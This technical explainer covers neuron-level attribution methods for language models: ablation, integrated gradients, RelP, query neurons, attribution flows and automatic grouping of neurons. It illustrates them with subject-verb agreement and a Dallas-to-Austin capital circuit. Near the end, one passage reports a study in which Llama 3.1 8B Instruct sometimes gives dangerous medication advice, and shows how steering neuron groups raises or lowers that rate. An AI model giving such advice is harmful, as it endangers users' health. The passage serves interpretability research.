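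Single neurons do part of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons did the repair changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, they listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists.

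Why models do this is unclear. Dropout doesn't explain it in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a provisional guess and that many layers correct whatever error remains, so a later layer will make a correction that an earlier one has not. In support, they describe a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank when they added extra copies of its output to its input, as if the head did less because the correction had already been made. However, they noticed no repair for some heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

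These experiments removed heads or whole layers, and a single neuron usually writes much less to the residual stream, so they don't show how much self-repair follows the removal of one neuron. Ablating one neuron at a time can still hide a neuron's importance, as it did for the six redundant neurons that Shilov and colleagues found.

A small total effect therefore doesn't prove that a neuron contributes nothing in the intact model. If a component has a large direct effect but removing it changes nothing, Rushing and Nanda leave open whether to call it irrelevant or important but replaceable. They are less worried about circuit searches, where the only question is whether a component belongs to the circuit. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they would stand out even if repair hid much of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

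### Activation times gradient

A gradient gives an estimate for every neuron at once. The derivative $\partial Y/\partial n$ is the rate at which the output changes as one changes the neuron's activation slightly. Multiplying it by the distance to the replacement value gives

$$\text{TE} \approx (n-n')\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}.$$

If the replacement is zero, this is activation times gradient. If the replacement comes from a counterfactual prompt, it is Neel Nanda's attribution patching, which needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the derivatives for all neurons at all positions at once, and these derivatives include the neurons' effects through later layers.

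The estimate is exact only if the rate stays the same between the original activation and its replacement. In the example, the rate at an activation of 4 is 1.5, of which 0.5 is direct and 1 comes from the later neuron. For mean ablation, the estimate is (4 − 3) × 1.5 = 1.5, which is correct. For zero ablation, the estimate is 6 but the true effect is 4, because the later neuron stops responding when the activation falls below 2. The gradient can also give an underestimate. On a prompt where the activation is 1, the rate is only 0.5, so the estimated increase in the output from raising the activation to 4 is 1.5, while the actual increase is 3.5.

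### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with a changing rate by averaging it along a path from a baseline $n'$ to the actual activation:

$$\text{IG} = (n-n')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n'+\alpha(n-n')}\,d\alpha .$$

Between 0 and 4, the rate is 0.5 for the first half and 1.5 for the second. The average rate is 1, so the score is 1 × 4 = 4, the correct total effect. The score is always correct in this case because the integral of a derivative equals the difference between the endpoints. But if only one neuron changes, there is no reason to use the method, since a single ablation gives the same number.

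The method saves computation only if many neurons move along the path together. Their scores then add up to their joint effect, but a neuron's score no longer equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone. For example, suppose two activations of 2 and 3 multiply to give an output of 6. Setting either to zero removes the whole output, so each has a total effect of 6. If both rise from zero together, the gradient of the output with respect to the first activation rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the first activation scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second also scores 3, for a total of 6.

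The original method, from 2017, varies the model's input along the path and divides the output among the parts of that input. Applications to neurons differ in what they vary. Conductance also varies the input but credits each neuron according to how its activation changes along the path. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled extension to internal units, but in their main experiments they used a more common variant, which varies the activations themselves as if they were inputs. They approximated the integral with ten points, which took ten backward passes.

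### Knowledge neurons

Integrated gradients became known in neuron-level attribution through Damai Dai and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that particular MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express particular facts. To find them, they gave the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of China is ___". They then scored each neuron by integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its actual value. Neurons with high scores count as the knowledge neurons for that fact.

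Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, object to two parts of this procedure. They argue that a neuron with an activation of zero still carries information, so zero is not a neutral baseline. They instead replace one word of the prompt at a time with a token that has no specific meaning, and derive the baseline from the resulting sentences. They also note that earlier work used a single wording for each fact in a given language. Rephrasing a question can change a model's answer, and it also changes which neurons are selected. They therefore combined scores from several wordings in seven languages and accounted for how much the scores varied.

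Jingcheng Niu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2024. They found that methods for editing facts through MLP neurons could also change grammatical behaviour, and concluded that calling these neurons a store of knowledge is at best an oversimplification. A neuron can strongly affect the prediction of "Beijing" without storing the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, for instance by promoting city names in general. An attribution score measures a neuron's influence on an output, but establishing what the neuron represents takes further tests.

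### RelP

A third estimate needs only one backward pass but takes the gradient in a modified version of the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score back from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

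The method runs the model normally on a prompt and then freezes parts of its nonlinear operations at the values they took. In the table, $\text{fix}(\cdot)$ marks a number that is held constant when taking the gradient. SiLU is another name for Swish, and $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Operation | Original form | Form used for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i/s$ | $x_i/\text{fix}(s)$ |
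| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $z\,\text{fix}(\sigma(z))$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | $\sum_k \text{fix}(A_k)\,v_k$ |
| Gated product | $g\,h$ | $\tfrac12\,g\,h+\tfrac12\,\text{fix}(g\,h)$ |

The score is then $n-n'$ times the gradient in this linearised model. The outputs stay the same, and only the gradient changes. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so input times gradient gives a score of 0. With $\sigma$ frozen, the score is −0.28, the same as the output. At an input of 2, the ordinary gradient gives 2.18, while the frozen form gives 1.76, which again equals the output.

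The last row of the table is the half rule, which prevents double counting. In a gated product of 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient is 3 for the first branch and 2 for the second. Multiplying each branch's value by its gradient gives both branches a score of 6, for a total of 12 when the output is 6. Halving both gradients gives each branch 3 and restores the total of 6. Without the rule, the score would double every time a path went through a gated MLP, so an effect that passed through five of them would count 32 times. Integrated gradients also gave scores of 3 and 3 when both activations moved from zero together, but with the half rule one gradient is enough.

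Jantsch and colleagues let the split vary by giving the two branches adjustable weights that add up to 1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the branches 4.8 and 1.2, which still add up to 6. They use equal weights by default because these worked reliably across their tests. When they varied the weights for MLPs and attention together, their scores for individual components were most accurate with most of the weight on gates and attention patterns.

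### What conservation guarantees

The half rule makes RelP satisfy conservation, which means that, with a zero baseline and ignoring constant terms, the scores passed back through each layer add up to the output. The scores of all neurons in the model don't necessarily add up to the output, because total effects overlap whenever one neuron acts through another. For example, if an early neuron raises a logit by 3 only by activating a later one, both neurons can get a score of 3, although the logit rises by only 3 in total. Total effects, unlike direct scores, are therefore not shares of the output.

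Conservation also doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the result of ablation. In the example with the threshold at 2, RelP gives the first neuron a score of 6 and the constant that sets the threshold a score of −2. The scores add up to the output of 4, but ablating the neuron lowers the output by 4, not 6.

Freezing also leaves out some real effects. For a neuron in the last layer, the RelP score is the frozen-scale direct score, so an entropy neuron that acts mainly by changing the scale scores close to zero. With the attention weights frozen, the score also leaves out a neuron's effect on where a head attends and includes only its effect on the information the head moves. This may sometimes be an advantage. If a backup head compensates for an ablation by attending to a different word, the frozen model leaves out that response, and the score stays closer to the neuron's effect in the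 intact model.

### How well the estimates match ablation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and RelP with the effects of actually replacing activations. The model had to complete sentences like "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the right answer is "Tom". They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects for whole MLP outputs.

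| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better in every model, and in GPT-2 Large the ordinary gradient was useless. For attention outputs, RelP's gain was mostly small, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching was slightly better. Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not in these runs. Results labeled RelP can therefore come from different calculations.

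The much lower correlation in Qwen2-7B matters because it was the largest model tested and has a modern gated architecture. The comparison also covers whole sublayers, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are for single neurons. Nor does a correlation show whether the scores have the right scale, since it would still be 1 if every score were twice the true effect.

Jantsch and colleagues ran a similar check on their method, which also sends a target backwards through a partly frozen model. They scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of name task, then measured each head's effect by activation patching. The scores and measured effects had a correlation of 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 70% of their heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. Their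 treatment of attention breaks conservation, losing about 2.3% per layer, so a method can evidently find the most important components without conserving the total.

The calculation is simple in practice. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a page in the documentation for the LXT software, shows how to modify Llama 3.1 8B for this kind of propagation, run one backward pass and multiply the stored activations by their gradients. Its example traces the residual stream, but the same multiplication gives scores for neurons.

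### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested neuron scores by building circuits for subject-verb agreement, using four tasks from an existing benchmark. Each prompt stops before a verb, and the model has to give a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct and rival verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
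| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

Every prompt has a counterfactual partner in which the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse. Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units. For each task, they averaged each unit's scores over 300 training pairs and kept the $k$ highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

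Let $m(C)$ be the average difference between the correct and the rival verb's logits when only the circuit $C$ is intact and every unit outside it is at its average activation. Let $m(\bar C)$ be the difference when the circuit itself is ablated and the other units are intact. With $m(M)$ for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with all units ablated, the two measures are

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

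Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5 and the fully ablated model has a difference of 1. If the circuit alone gives 4, its faithfulness is 3/4. If ablating the circuit leaves a difference of 2, its completeness is 1/4. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Completeness detects circuits that are sufficient but not necessary. If two separate groups of neurons could each do the whole job, a circuit made from one of them would score 1 on both measures.

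The choice of unit made the largest difference. The hundredfold advantage of MLP neurons over coordinates of the MLP output comes from these tests, with scores from integrated gradients. The neurons' scores had more extreme values, so a few top neurons covered more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

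RelP made the neuron circuits even smaller. About 200 neurons, counted by position, were enough for nearly ideal faithfulness and completeness, and computing the scores required one backward pass instead of ten. RelP also gave more faithful circuits for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight features for every entry in the vectors they decompose. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits to do equally well. With RelP, they no longer had to be larger than circuits of MLP output features. RelP improved those feature circuits only slightly and didn't improve circuits of residual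 stream features.

The selected neurons look plausible for the task. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition after it, they found mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to grammatical number, including one in layer 17 that activates on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons were in very late layers and seem to encode the number of the upcoming verb. Arora and colleagues chose these examples by inspection, so the examples illustrate the result but don't test it separately.

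### Runs without pairs and with other models

Counterfactual prompts are often unavailable outside benchmarks. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the original prompts and computed the scores from a baseline of zero. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were again considerably smaller than the alternatives, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The order was the same when they tested these circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

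Arora and colleagues also tested two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with autoencoders from a different collection. In Gemma-2-2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and they came close to the autoencoder features. Increasing the number of features per autoencoder from about 16,000 to 65,000 made little difference. The results for Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern, though it was tested only with the smaller autoencoders.

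### What the agreement results depend on

All of these sentences come from templates, and in each task, words with the same role appear at the same positions in both the training and test prompts. The runs without pairs kept the templates, and the evaluation still used a known rival verb. These runs show that the scores can be computed without counterfactual prompts, but not that a circuit of similar size would work for ordinary text, where the relevant noun could be anywhere.

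Mean ablation also makes the task easier. Every prompt in a task has the same structure, so the average activations probably still carry the information that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to supply whether it is singular or plural. The attention heads are not part of a neuron circuit, so they keep running and can move this information between positions. About 200 neurons are therefore enough to restore the choice between two verb forms, but they couldn't complete the sentence on their own. Neurons were still the best unit under zero ablation, which removes the average activations as well, but the figure of 200 comes from the runs with pairs and mean ablation.

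Autoencoders don't reproduce activations perfectly, and Arora and colleagues let a circuit include the remaining error as a single unit. This favours the autoencoders, because the error is a whole vector that can contain a lot of information. Neurons still matched them. However, the comparison used only two sets of autoencoders, Llama Scope and the Gemma collection, so it doesn't establish how neurons compare with autoencoders in general. Autoencoders that split the activations into more useful features might need even smaller circuits.

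Results from a smaller model, Pythia-70M, point the other way. In the agreement circuits that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built, about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. They also used RelP, so the attribution method can't explain the difference from Llama, but the definition of a neuron might. They followed earlier work that, according to Arora and colleagues, used coordinates of the MLP output as its neurons. The models and autoencoders also differ, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

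RelP's advantage is less clear for larger units. Arora and colleagues tested it on a public benchmark for finding the important connections between attention heads and MLP sublayers in Llama 3.1. The score is the distance from ideal faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes. RelP and an ordinary gradient method both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, although Arora and colleagues reported only the best-performing version of RelP. Each method did better on two tasks, and they tied on the fifth. An MLP sublayer adds up the effects of thousands of neurons, so errors in the neurons' separate scores may partly cancel.

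Even an accurate total effect is only one number per neuron, so it doesn't show which later neurons carried the effect to the output. Tracing that route also requires scoring the connections between neurons.

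## How neurons activate later neurons

A neuron's total effect measures how much the output changes when the neuron is removed, but not how the neuron causes that change. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One neuron activates on "Dallas" and writes (1, 0), which stands for Texas, to the residual stream. Another activates on "capital" and writes (0, 1). A later neuron's activation is the sum of the two coordinates minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. It adds 3 times its activation to the logit of "Austin". When both earlier neurons write, the later neuron's activation is 1, so the logit rises by 3.

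The direct scores are 0, 0 and 3, so the late neuron is credited with the whole answer, even though the answer also depended on the other two. The total effects are 3, 3 and 3, because removing any of the three neurons stops the late one from adding anything. Neither set of scores shows that the first two neurons act through the third. Showing this requires a score for each pair of neurons.

### Query neurons

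Yu and Ananiadou proposed a simple score of this kind. In an MLP without gates, a neuron's activation depends on the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum of writes, each earlier neuron supplies one term of that dot product. For an earlier neuron $i$ and a value neuron $j$, the term is

$$n_i\,(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot w_{\text{in},j}).$$

The query neurons of $j$ are the earlier neurons with the largest terms. In the Dallas example, the first two neurons each score 1. A query neuron can score highly even if the vector it writes to the residual stream is orthogonal to the answer's unembedding vector.

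The score leaves out the nonlinear function. Yu and Ananiadou say this usually doesn't change which earlier neurons help most, which is reasonable for ReLU because it acts on the sum of all the terms and never decreases as the sum grows. Their formulas also omit the normalisation before the MLP. As with direct scores, omitting the scale doesn't change the neurons' order, but omitting the learned gains can, because they multiply each coordinate separately. For example, the write (1, 1) has a dot product of 0 with the input vector (1, −1), but gains of 2 and 0.5 turn the write into (2, 0.5) and the dot product into 1.5.

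Gates cause a bigger problem because neurons in Llama-7B have two input vectors, and the published formulas contain only one. Suppose a neuron has a gate input of 2 and a second dot product of 1.5, which gives an activation of 2.64. If an earlier write contributed 1 to the second dot product and nothing to the gate input, the activation without that write would be 0.88, yet a query score computed with the gate vector is 0. The score can also have the wrong sign. If the second dot product is −1.5, a write that raises the gate input from 1 to 2 has a positive score but moves the activation from −1.10 to −2.64.

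These two problems don't arise for attention neurons, which have no gate. Yu and Ananiadou find the MLP neurons that feed them by computing the dot products at every token position and taking a weighted sum. This still misses neurons that matter because they change where the head attends.

### Removing value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou tested value and query neurons on their factual questions. For each sentence, they zeroed the top 300 value neurons (200 attention and 100 MLP). In a separate test, they zeroed the top 1,000 query neurons in shallower MLP layers, chosen because they help activate the attention value neurons. The table shows the percentage drop in the correct token's mean reciprocal rank and probability.

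| Neurons removed | GPT2-large: MRR | GPT2-large: probability | Llama-7B: MRR | Llama-7B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 value neurons | 96.3% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 query neurons | 92% | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Removing 300 random neurons lowered the two measures by only 0.22% and 0.14%, and removing 1,000 lowered them by 0.8% and 1.1%. Early neurons that add little to the answer directly can therefore be almost as necessary as the neurons that produce it directly.

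This doesn't show that the query neurons worked out the particular fact. A random neuron usually writes very little, so random removal is a weak control. Removing 1,000 early neurons with large writes might damage almost any prediction. Yu and Ananiadou ran a better control for attention heads. In Llama-7B, removing the top 1% of heads for one type of answer lowered the probability of such answers by 48.2%, but lowered the probability of unrelated answers by only 8.7%. The same comparison for query neurons would help separate their effect on specific facts from their effect on general processing.

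Judging by the scores, shallow and middle MLP layers do most to activate the attention value neurons, and medium-deep attention layers do most to activate the MLP value neurons. Several attention layers both contribute to the answer directly and activate later MLP neurons that contribute to it.

Query neurons are harder to interpret than value neurons. When Yu and Ananiadou multiplied output vectors by the unembedding matrix, most value neurons produced tokens related to the answer, but only a few query neurons did. This is unsurprising, since a neuron's output can activate a later neuron without resembling any token. The highest-ranked query neurons also vary more between sentences. In Llama-7B, only one query neuron ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences about languages, compared with 13 value neurons.

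### Edge weights and flows

A gradient can replace the dot product and take the gate and the normalisation into account. Arora and colleagues use the linearised model from RelP for this purpose. The edge weight from neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ is the earlier activation times the rate at which the later activation changes with it:

$$E_{i\to j}=n_i\,\frac{\partial n_j}{\partial n_i}.$$

If the later neuron has no gate and both neurons are at the same position with no other MLP between them, the edge weight is essentially the query score with the gains, the scale and the slope of the nonlinear function included. For a gated neuron, the edge weight covers both input vectors. In the example where a write added 1 to the second dot product, the edge weight is 0.88 instead of 0. Removing the write would lower the activation by 1.76. The edge weight is half that because RelP's half rule splits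 the credit for a product between its two factors.

An edge weight alone doesn't show whether the connection mattered for the output. Arora and colleagues therefore rescale it to what they call an attribution flow. With $A_j$ for the later neuron's own RelP score, the flow is

$$F_{i\to j}=\frac{E_{i\to j}}{n_j}\,A_j.$$

The fraction is the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier neuron. Suppose the later neuron has an activation of 4 and a score of 8 for the output, and the edge weight from the earlier neuron is 3. The flow is then ¾ × 8 = 6. If training had produced the same later neuron with both signs reversed, its activation would be −4 and the edge weight −3, but the flow would still be 6.

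One also has to decide whether an edge includes routes through other neurons. Suppose neuron S directly supplies 1 unit of neuron T's activation and also produces all of the activation of neuron M, which supplies another 2 units to T. If edges include indirect routes, S's influence on T is 3 and M's is 2. These add up to 5, although T's activation is only 3, because both include the 2 units that pass from S through M.

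To remove this overlap, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at every MLP between the two neurons, treating each MLP's output as a constant in the backward pass. The edge from S to T then has a weight of 1 and the edge from M to T a weight of 2, which add up correctly. The route through M still appears as two edges, from S to M and from M to T.

Even a direct edge can pass through attention heads. When an edge connects neurons at different token positions, some head must have moved the information between them. The graph contains only input tokens, neurons and logits, so it doesn't show which head moved the information or why the head attended to that position.

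### Testing the edges

Arora and colleagues tested the edges on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the edges between them, and kept the strongest. Stopping the gradients worked better than leaving them in place, and the resulting circuits scored better on both faithfulness and completeness than those from a version of integrated gradients. Faithfulness was above 80% with about 100,000 edges.

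The paper describes this number of edges as 10% of the candidates. But 1,000 neurons form at most 499,500 pairs, so 100,000 edges would be at least 20%. Neurons in the same layer can't be connected, so the true share is even higher. Either the number of edges or the percentage must be wrong, and in both cases the graph is much too large for a person to read.

The test also measures connections only indirectly. Arora and colleagues ablate a neuron only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. As described, the test doesn't cut individual connections between the neurons that remain. In the runs with paired prompts, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly ideal faithfulness, and 200 neurons have at most 19,900 pairs. The edge test is therefore mainly useful for comparing ways to compute edge weights, and it doesn't show that the selected connections produce the behaviour.

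### One linear graph for the whole model

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a graph from a single run without gradients. They extend the key-value reading of MLPs to attention heads, so that both return a weighted sum of entries, which are neurons in an MLP and token positions in a head. Fixing these weights at their values from that run lets them trace credit for a logit backwards through the whole model.

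The procedure starts from each component's direct contribution. It divides a component's credit among its entries, then divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that helped select it. For an MLP neuron, the second step uses the dot product of an earlier component's output with the neuron's input vector. This is Yu and Ananiadou's query score applied to whole components, with normalisation included.

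The first step is less convincing. In the last stage before the output, it credits neurons according to how far they write towards the target token. Further back, the main formula uses the component's own output as the direction, which gives each neuron its share in the step. For the three writes (3, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −2) from the earlier example, the second neuron would get the most credit even if the later neuron reads only the first coordinate. (The pseudocode seems to use the later component's output instead, which doesn't generally match what the later neuron reads either.)

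The credit can also add up to less than 100%. Dividing by a sum in which positive and negative terms nearly cancel would produce enormous scores, so Chen and colleagues don't let the divisor fall below 80% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. In the example, the dot products of the three writes with the whole output are 9, 24 and −8, so the divisor would be 32.8 instead of 25. The neurons would receive 27%, 73% and −24%, for a total of 76%. This limit applies whenever negative terms make up more than a tenth of the absolute total, which is probably common in an MLP with thousands of neurons.

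The graph improves on RelP by including what determined where a head attended. Each head passes its credit back in equal thirds through its queries, keys and values. The equal split is a convention, but it makes these routes visible. Chen and colleagues tested them in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the name that isn't repeated. Earlier experiments had found that heads that detect the repeated name feed heads that suppress it, which influence the heads that copy a name to the output. When Chen and colleagues left the first layer's heads out of the ranking, the graph recovered the three connections they checked, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. The expected type of head appeared in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better.

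Components in the first layer received high credit even when no name was repeated, but on such prompts the components in layers 2 to 6 that the earlier experiments had identified were among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a constant bias and conclude that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary for the task. They tested heads and whole MLPs in models without gated neurons, so the accuracy of the credit for single neurons is still unknown.

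Other researchers look for a single path instead of a graph. A method for vision transformers, presented at ICLR in 2025, selects one neuron per layer to maximize the selected neurons' combined influence on the output. Such a path is easy to read, but it can miss neurons that act together within a layer. If the "Texas" and "capital" neurons in the opening example were in the same layer, the path could include only one of them, although the answer depends on both.

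### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. They asked it 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer without writing out intermediate steps, the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

They traced the sum of the five highest next-token logits and kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand, which left 257 on the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions, sorted them into six groups, and steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

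| Group | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Yes, to capitals of other states |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 | No |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | Yes |

When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the model still answered with a state capital, but the wrong one. We would expect this if these neurons represent the state while others represent the request for a capital. Suppressing the "state" group may have failed because "Dallas" and "capital" could be enough to produce "Austin" without the word "state".

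Arora and colleagues also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079), on all 50 questions. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and compared the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron seems to help select the capital instead of the state. It can't be storing the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, because it has the same effect for many other states.

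This also suggests that the state is available inside the model as a possible answer, but not that the model must use it to find the capital. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California would be a stronger test. If the model then answered "Sacramento", it would have to be using the state to find the capital.

### How much depends on the hand selection

The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257 above the threshold, and the researchers favoured neurons that made sense to them. They also knew what to look for, because Jack Lindsey and colleagues had reported the same six categories in 2025, in a different model and with learned features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues call the agreement striking, but it may not be hard to find a few neurons that fit each category among 257.

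Some of the group names fit their neurons only loosely, so they make the groups look more uniform than they are. One of the two Dallas neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Both could still be useful here. For example, a neuron for Texan cities helps to identify Texas.

The steering experiments are better evidence than the match in categories because they don't depend on the descriptions. They show that most of the groups can influence the answer, but not that the 23 neurons would produce it without the other 234. Multiplying activations by as much as 4 or −4 may also push them to values they never take on ordinary text. Steering random groups of the same size with the same strength would be a useful comparison.

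The target also affects which neurons are selected. Like a single logit, the sum of the top five logits gives credit to neurons that raise all logits equally. The sum can also give a high score to a neuron that promotes "Texas" over "Austin" if both tokens are in the top five.

### Automatic grouping and description

Sorting such a graph by hand is slow. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling. For each neuron, it computes how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each of the top output logits. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

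The system measures the input similarity and output similarity of two neurons by cosine, replaces negative values with zero, and combines the two with a harmonic mean. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.2, the result is 0.32, whereas an ordinary mean would give 0.5. If they push the output in opposite directions, the result is 0. The system averages the results over prompts, and a clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups. In a test with 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with about 10% of pairs when the groups were made with k-means, a standard method.

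Tracing neurons back to input tokens also shows that the immediate context explains little of their activation. In a separate test on web text, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on more distant text, which a label based on the words around a strong activation can miss.

Language models then write the labels. One model proposes a description of a group, and another predicts the group's scores from that description alone. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measures the description's quality. On eight groups that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question, descriptions by a human expert averaged 0.78 for inputs and 0.65 for outputs, and those by language models averaged 0.77 and 0.81. The comparison gives the language models an advantage, because the system generated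 20 candidate descriptions for each group and kept the one that scored best.

Using its own groups, the system recovered much of the Dallas circuit. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled as promoting the first token of a capital made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Zeroing a "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which could be the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of the neighbouring state. The system also found a group that suppresses southern capitals, which the hand-picked circuit lacked. Zeroing this group raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

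Automation removes the temptation to pick only neurons that fit the expected explanation, but researchers still have to make some decisions. Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for the capitals. The groups were also not clearly separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter and more distinct groups. Different settings could therefore divide the same neurons quite differently.

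In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler approach, having GPT-5 mini describe each unit in a graph and then sort the descriptions into groups. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with transcoder features instead of neurons. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activations raised it. Annotating a small graph this way cost about five cents, while a person can take one or two hours to annotate a graph fully.

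The language model's prompt also included the question and the top predictions, so the model could have guessed the intermediate step from those. The prompt instructed it to take group names only from the descriptions, but it may not have done so. The interventions are better evidence, because a group with the right name but the wrong features would probably not have had these effects. On arithmetic, where the names are harder to guess, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the structure known from other work.

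In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo warn that researchers often don't check automatic labels of individual features by intervening in the model. A second experiment with ADAG shows why interventions matter for groups of neurons too. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. They traced more than 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups and measured how each group's score correlated with the rate of harmful answers across variants. They then steered single groups on the original prompt, where 28% of answers were harmful without steering.

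| Automatic label | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers with group at zero | Harmful answers with group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggest, but the other three did not. The label and correlation of the "medication safety deflection" group suggest that it protects against harmful answers, but zeroing it eliminated those answers. Zeroing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the rate of harmful answers. A label can accurately describe which words activate a group and which tokens it promotes, yet still mislead readers about the effect of zeroing the group.

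## Neurons that respond to several concepts

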